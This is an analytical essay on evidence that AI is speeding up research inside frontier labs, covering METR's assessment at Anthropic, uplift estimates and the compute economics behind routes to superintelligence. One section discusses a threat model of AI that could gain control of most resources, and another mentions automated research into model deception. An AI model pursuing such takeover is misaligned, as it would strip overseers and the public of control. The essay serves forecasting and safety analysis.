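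According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 1% of the company's research in March 2026 and 26% in August. Leading research is much more demanding than writing code for it. But these percentages don't measure how fast research progresses, and the 26% that Claude led might be the least important part.

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Interns carry out projects that other people choose and check, so the first goal is roughly a 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation and the second a 5. In September 2026, OpenAI published a report on the acceleration of its research. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that month that leading labs had made two disclosures in one week about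 AI increasingly building the next version of itself.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the researcher uplift implied by the eightfold increase in code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and AI helps only with the coding. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is M^β, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. This gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

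The model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. Kwa tried other values and found that they hardly changed the answer:

| Elasticity | Speed-up for each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code can't replace other work, researchers who code faster will spend the time they save on that other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding enormously more productive. If extra code can replace other work, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would yield the same amount of code. The uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases.

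The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. A more serious objection is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers' finished contributions were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to about 2.

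Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Researchers may write more code because it has become more fun. But AI presumably helps with other work too. If it made that work only 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

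This doesn't mean Anthropic's research as a whole went 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested that research speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a 2.5-fold uplift in labour with no extra chips makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

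The formula also shows a conflict between two of Anthropic's statements. The fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll, in which 130 people compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI. By the formula, a gain that large should have made research 2.1 times as fast. Yet in April, in the technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress. Staff most likely overestimated their gains, and Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, or to admit it if the survey was very low-effort.

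METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the survey to support its view that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's reviewers agreed about the risk, but mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. They objected to the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. They also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

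### Trials with programmers

A 2025 trial gave METR reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used AI from early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to the developers' inexperience with it.

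That result no longer describes how AI affects programmers. METR later could not run another such trial because developers were too keen to use AI. In a survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift from AI at a factor of around two on average, though the first trial shows why these self-reports need checking.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

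The 1.8 measures only the gain from switching models, not whatever Opus 4.6 already added, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot covered a single task with a clear numerical score, so people might gain far less on a project where they first have to decide what to measure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment draws on much more evidence than the pilot. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR didn't try those models itself.

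The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Most fitted the data about equally well, but they gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

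When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either way, the 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Most of the METR team still thought a doubling was likely, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

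*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. It argues that these models rule out a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, an explanation that could fit the released models alone. If better AI were speeding up research, we would expect a lasting change of pace, but a new method discovered by people could also cause one. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

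METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) rightly describes the 80% as tentative. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

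METR also looked for anything that might stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and found no significant bottleneck. This finding bears on the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion, which is that a limited supply of chips would hold it back. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a company that can keep buying chips may avoid a shortage that would soon stop progress at a company with a fixed supply.

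The benchmarks also limit the finding. The AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can mark, and Anthropic's models are getting close to the top scores on many of its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with METR's tests of publicly available models, and say that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

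### Redactions and interests

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

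Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which probably deserves a fair amount of trust, but not complete trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One member of its team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

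Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the sale could be the largest of its kind ever, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Rapid progress might appeal to investors, and secrecy protects the methods that make the company valuable. But Anthropic also has reasons to understate the acceleration. Its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and under its own safety policy, a doubling of progress due to AI is a warning threshold.

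Anthropic's public statements have understated the speed-up from AI at least once. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using data from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator and concluded that the public report understated what was happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet"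 that threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

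1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute has not been growing faster than before. If each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
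2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, it needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of people still grows at roughly its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, and after several months Cotra puts it at perhaps 10.

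The third step is very sensitive to the returns to research effort, r. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. They are now about 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been on the old trend. If r is 1, further improvements are 2.3 times as hard to find, so research effort has to be 2.5 × 2.3 ≈ 5.7 times as large. Under Cotra's second step, this takes more than 30 times the labour. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, it takes about 15 times the labour. Ten times the labour is therefore a fairly modest figure if the pace has doubled and the rest of the calculation is right.

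Cotra compares an uplift of ten to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything sped up, including their thinking and talking. Giving each researcher a team of ten people wouldn't achieve as much, because the team would have to coordinate. She notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 in informal polls. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The closeness of 12 to ten may well be a coincidence.

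Cotra then asks how soon such acceleration could lead to superintelligence if it compounds. A doubled pace alone doesn't show that it will compound. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by about 9% per index point, less than the 15% required for a self-sustaining loop. An uplift of ten by October would suggest that the 9% figure has risen since, but that uplift comes from a model of the acceleration rather than direct measurement.

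### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers set up four times as many experiments, a sensible company will buy or reassign enough chips to run them.

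Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, under which research goes four times as fast if AI multiplies research labour by four and the company also uses four times the experiment compute. The extra labour alone would have made it about 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone about 1.9 times. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, 44% of the acceleration comes from AI and 36% from compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

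Some of the staff METR interviewed describe something similar. One said the work was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, also gives the argument's main weakness, which is that extra chips may get more expensive as the company takes them away from training and paying customers. In that case, the company would add fewer chips, and AI would deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

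Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady growth, however fast, can't explain a change of pace. Tadepalli's argument requires experiment compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, but the company could do much to settle the question by publishing a long enough record of how it divides its compute.

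METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. In Tadepalli's account, the company adds chips because AI has made researchers more productive. Without AI, neither the labour nor the chips would have increased, so AI could reasonably get credit for both. But if the company couldn't get the chips, nearly half of this AI-driven acceleration would disappear. For whether automated research can come before broad automation, the size of that loss matters more than how much credit AI gets, because it indicates how much the research feedback loop still depends on outside chips.

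Extra experiment compute would also lower Cotra's estimate. She squares the speed-up in algorithmic progress because she assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than before. If it grew in proportion to labour, the squaring is unnecessary, and an uplift of only 2 to 3, close to Kwa's estimate for the spring, would have been enough to start the acceleration. Either an uplift of ten or a large contribution from extra chips could therefore explain the doubling, and the public evidence doesn't favour either very strongly.

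### The work AI still leaves to people

METR found that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggest this could change soon. For now, AI mostly helps people research faster. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

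AI can already do whole research projects if someone else chooses the problem and how to measure success. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is the main danger of relying on small experiments.

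*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can do original research on a problem that someone has already defined. The agents could try many ideas and keep whatever worked because each failure was measurable.

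AI does much worse when it has to judge an idea without testing it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

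However, the models' answers count as correct only if they match expert opinion, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. The low scores do not contradict Chan, Winter and colleagues' report that AI is sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. AI may be good at guessing whether a change will raise a score but poor at recognising which questions are worth asking.

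Anthropic argues that the acceleration could continue even if Claude's judgement were poor, because most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If people spent nearly all their time choosing directions and Claude did everything else, each person could direct far more research. This is plausible for small experiments, where a bad idea wastes little. But a company can't try every option for its next large training run, and a mistake could set it back months.

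Finding out why something has broken is also still difficult for AI, as GPT-6's failures on OpenAI's debugging tasks show. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude solved 76% of the staff's most open-ended coding problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one case, Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes of tens of thousands of training jobs to a single obscure setting, which would normally take a person two or three days. But another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and even by its count, a person still had to correct or finish the work on about a quarter of these problems.

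## Whether the route runs through the wider economy

Somebody outside the laboratory has to make the chips that AI research uses, and somebody has to pay for them. In the economic feedback loop, AI's earnings, or the economic growth it brings, pay for more chips, power and data. If research can't get far without this loop, superintelligence may have to wait until AI has taken over much of ordinary work. How much work AI must take over first depends on whose money has to grow and how hard it is to turn money into chips.

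### One company's revenue and the whole economy's output

Revenue from AI can pay for research long before AI has automated most work. An AI company that raises its annual sales from $10 billion to $100 billion has far more to spend on research, yet the extra $90 billion is less than a thousandth of world output. Customers may have paid most of it for help with programming, without replacing any workers.

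When Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loop to their model of research, they let output stand for either GDP or the revenue of one AI company. They call the effects at company scale "self-evidently already occurring" and point out that these could speed up AI even if GDP hardly changed.

In the model, progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

- the research loop, in which better AI improves algorithms
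- the loop in which extra output pays for training compute and data
- the loop in which extra output pays for the compute used in research

Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated the two economic loops, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They found that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index had made research at most about 9% more productive, while the research loop needs 15% to sustain itself. The research loop therefore had a strength of about 0.6, and the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Each 1% of extra training compute adds about 0.065 points to the index. If one point raises output by y%, and spending on compute rises by the same percentage, the loop through training compute has a strength of 0.065y. Compute has roughly two thirds of the weight in research, so the loop through research compute adds about 0.043y. Together they reach 0.4 when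 y is about 3.7.

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At 3.7% per point, AI would have to raise GDP by about 65% a year, far more than it has. But leading AI companies have roughly tripled their revenue each year, or about 8% per point, which is twice what the condition requires.

This calculation overstates the company-scale loop. Some of the revenue came from customers discovering what existing models could do, and no company can triple its sales for long. It also leaves out any rise in chip prices as a company buys more, which is reasonable for one small buyer but not for the whole industry. Still, it shows how the loop could be strong for AI companies while national statistics barely move.

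Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Research can therefore get even further ahead of the rest of the economy, as long as investors stay confident.

### How much automation explosive growth would take

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy-wide version of the loop. It defines explosive growth as growth that accelerates until, in the model, output becomes infinite on a definite date.

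In an ordinary economy, reinvesting output in machines brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. Companies can overcome this limit by buying AI that does the workers' tasks. The AI produces goods and also does research that improves software, chips and other technology, so each dollar buys more AI work. Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

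Whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double long-run growth.

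Some invented values, chosen to land near this result, show how such a small share could be enough. Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes chips 5% better and software 2% better, and 1% more labour raises output by 0.5%. If AI does 13% of the tasks in each sector, 1% more AI labour has these effects:

- Research effort on chips rises by 0.13%, so chips become 0.65% better.
- Research effort on software also rises by 0.13%, so software becomes 0.26% better.
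- Output rises by 0.065%, and the economy can buy that many more chips.

Together, these increase the amount of AI labour by about 0.98%, almost as much as the original 1%. Slightly more automation would cause explosive economic growth.

Chip research accounts for two thirds of the effect in this example. Without it, AI would have to automate 40% of tasks instead of 13%. In the published model also, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in goods production, because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns. Chip research is harder to automate than software research because developing a manufacturing process requires physical experiments.

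By the same reasoning, the software-driven route can work with lower returns to software research if AI also does a small share of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. With the invented values above, that 5% contributes about 0.28 of the required 1, so the returns to software research (r) need to be only about 0.73. Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate of r, 0.96, would be enough in this case, though it is too low without the automation in other sectors.

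If 13% is roughly right, the economic loop could take off while people still did seven eighths of all work. But the figure includes physical work, and it counts only tasks that AI performs, not those it helps with. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth. They also assume that tasks left to people never hold back the rest, so AI can raise output without limit by doing more and more of the same 13% of tasks. Other economists strongly dispute this assumption.

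### Tasks left to people as weak links

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that every task is essential, as every link of a chain is. A hospital with infinitely many perfect diagnoses still needs someone to move the patients. In their model the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so tasks are strong complements. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

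(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. The table applies this to software, about 2% of US GDP, and to half of all labour, about a third of GDP, which they use to represent cognitive work.

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson and colleagues' 13% figure belongs to the bottom row. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, AI that did an infinite amount of office work would raise output by less than 20%.

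Historical data give some support to weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks American businesses had automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If the elasticity were 1 and tasks were equally important, capital's share would have risen with the share of automated tasks to 81%. But the automation figures came from asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge when machines had taken them over, an approach Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. One of their main findings is that machines improve faster than people at the same kind of task, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Halving the rate of automation lowers that minimum to 0.1.

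In their simulations of the future, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this fast case takes decades, because the last few tasks hold back everything else until AI takes them over.

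The two models differ in more than the elasticity:

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 1 in the main result | 0.3 |
| Research | Separate sectors for software, chips and other technology | One stock of ideas for the whole economy |
| Automation of research | Can run ahead of other sectors | Keeps pace with the rest of the economy |
| Speed of automation | Chosen by the modellers | Rises as ideas accumulate |

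The part of Jones and Tonetti's model that matters most for the order of events is its treatment of research. In the model, people make ideas out of the same goods as everything else, so a single process automates both research and production, and AI research can't come first whatever the other numbers are. Jones and Tonetti also take their returns to research from the economy as a whole, where doubling research effort has produced roughly a third of a doubling in ideas. For AI software, the estimates are around one doubling or more. Their results are a good reason to doubt an early boom in GDP, but they are little evidence about what happens inside a company that automates its own research.

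Economic output is also a poor guide to AI capability. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI that is infinitely productive at all cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth, yet such an AI would surely count as superintelligence. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI has to automate the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates, but that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to break into a bank or a virology laboratory.

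Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Nobody knows whether automation will be that fast. If bottlenecks slow the whole economy, AI companies lose some of the growth that might have paid for chips, but they can still take a larger share of the existing economy.

### A model in which automation and investment rise together

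Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how automation and investment could drive each other. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and research on AI software and hardware, and tries to make the total value of consumption over time as large as possible. Each round works like this:

1. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute.
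2. The planner splits the compute between training and running AI. More training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more running compute supplies more digital workers for those tasks.
3. Automated tasks raise output. Displaced workers either move to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force, depending on the user's settings.
4. Higher output, and the prospect of automating still more, justify further investment.

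In Epoch AI's GATE model, adjustment costs make it expensive to expand the stock of chips or equipment very quickly, and users can also limit energy. According to *Announcing GATE*, large gains in output still arrive over roughly a decade, even though the model allows for bottlenecks between tasks.

The default results are hard to believe. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the hosts were astonished that it had world output growing by 23% in 2027, compared with the normal rate of about 3% a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that did all their work would capture much of that value.

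Real investors don't know in advance that full automation will succeed, and they keep only part of the benefit if it does. The model also assumes, as Epoch AI acknowledges, that software can replace people at every task without robots, which particularly favors the case for broad automation. The model leaves out data shortages as well.

Actual investment implies much more modest expectations. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (August 2026) describes an attempt to infer expected economic gains from AI companies' spending plans, assuming the plans are rational. In the moderate scenario, AI adds five percentage points to GDP by 2030. Higher estimates reach 58 points but depend on speculative further booms.

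*GATE* gives a worked example of the uneven sequence, in which investment and automation overlap. But in the model, AI speeds up research mainly by growing the economy, which can then fund more research. A laboratory whose AI does the research directly could progress faster than the model allows.

### Whether AI has to multiply chip production first

Chip research and the construction of chip factories both strengthen the loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, but the loops more likely to work are also slower.

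Greenblatt and Mallen therefore ask whether a leading company could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had raised chip production more than tenfold. This question is narrower than whether software alone could produce an explosion. They call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of gaining control of most resources, perhaps with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. That bar is similarly high to superintelligence, though not the same.

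The tenfold increase matters because everyone would see that AI was transforming industry, and governments and suppliers would get a say in what happened next. An AI company would have to work closely with firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and wait for new factories.

Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 75% chance that a company could reach takeover-capable AI without this increase, if AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040. They put the chance that this will actually happen at about 60%. The two figures are close because expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a company that can do without it probably will. They call both figures provisional.

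They think a software-driven explosion is only one way it could happen. Automated research might give a single large boost that is enough without compounding. Researchers might discover a much better kind of algorithm. A company might also use revenue or investors' money to buy many more of the chips that factories already know how to make.

One reader objected that AI has always advanced by increasing chips, spending and algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to outpace the other two at this particular level of ability. Greenblatt replied that he gave a software-driven explosion about a 50% chance, and supported this with a calculation he later withdrew as mistaken.

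Greenblatt's calculation can be corrected using his own inputs. He thought software had been improving about 3.5-fold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold. With 40% of the weight on compute and 60% on labour, research effort grew about 2.3-fold a year (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6), which makes r about 1.5. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour's 60% counts, which gives 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. He also guessed that doubling training efficiency slightly more than doubles the work AI can do, which raises the result to 0.99. This estimate fits a 50% chance quite well, but it is too close to the threshold to show which side the true value is on.

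### What tenfold means when chips are already multiplying

The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 23 months without any new help from AI. Greenblatt and Mallen therefore count only a tenfold increase above the existing trend. Over two years, the trend alone gives about an elevenfold increase, so passing their threshold would take about a 109-fold increase.

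Expansion paid for by AI's own earnings counts towards the tenfold increase, but expansion that investors fund in the hope of future earnings does not. This distinction is getting harder to draw because chip orders are now paid for by a mixture of both. AI revenue could also keep the old trend going after it would otherwise have slowed. The economic loop would then be essential to the trend without ever producing a visible jump.

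The trend could slow because part of it has come from taking over existing factories. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips used around 15% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. Switching all of that capacity to AI would multiply production by 6.7, enough for about 19 months of growth at the recent rate. Better designs and new factories would extend that period, but phones and laptops need some of the same capacity. Once AI chips are using all the capacity they can get, further growth depends much more on building new factories.

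China shows how much chip plants matter. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but makes far fewer advanced chips, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

In the United States, power and local consent cause more trouble. Companies cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects after local opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to a count in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion. This is less than Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now sells in a quarter, so opposition has so far been more of a nuisance than a barrier.

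### Who is paying for the chips

Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's revenue had reached $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). About 93% of that came from data centres, a rate of more than $400 billion a year.

The leading AI developers earn much less. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Such totals depend on accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two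 months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Cloud companies buy many of the chips and rent them out or use them in their own products, so AI developers' revenue doesn't have to cover the whole bill. Someone's revenue must eventually cover it all, but lenders are covering part of it for now. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread more easily, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

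Even without a crisis, spending on AI can't keep multiplying. If AI took 1% of world output and its share tripled every year, it would need all of world output after a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, on how AI could "run out of GDP". Chips that deliver more compute per dollar postpone this limit. Beyond that point, compute can keep growing at its old pace only if AI makes chips much cheaper or the economy much larger, so the case for broad automation becomes considerably stronger.

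### If the money stops

OpenAI, a leading developer, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Revenue covered a little under half of its costs. Without new money from investors, OpenAI would have to cut spending by about half or earn much more from the same chips.

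If labour can partly replace compute, research would slow by a smaller percentage than spending falls. If compute has a 40% weight, as in Greenblatt's calculation, halving the compute for experiments slows research by about 24%. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, research could slow by nearly half. A company could protect research by moving chips away from customers, but it would then lose its remaining revenue.

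A milder stall, in which companies keep their chips but stop adding to them, would also slow progress. Growth in training compute has supplied perhaps half of the growth in effective compute. If Cotra is right that Anthropic's algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before, the company's models would still improve at 1 to 1.5 times the pace of 2024 and 2025, instead of 1.5 to 2 times. That pace might not last, because experiment compute would have stopped growing too. Whether progress then slowed or sped up would depend on the disputed values of r and the elasticity between labour and compute.

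A stall is therefore unlikely to end the research route, but it could make it take years instead of months. The chips would still exist, and developers with other sources of profit could buy or rent them cheaply from those that failed. Older chips would gradually wear out or cost too much to run.

A crash might also bring broad automation forward, because companies have tended to wait for downturns to lay off workers whose jobs they can automate. It would then speed up the route to superintelligence that runs through the wider economy, while slowing the one that runs through automated AI research.

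## Whether faster AI research would produce general superintelligence

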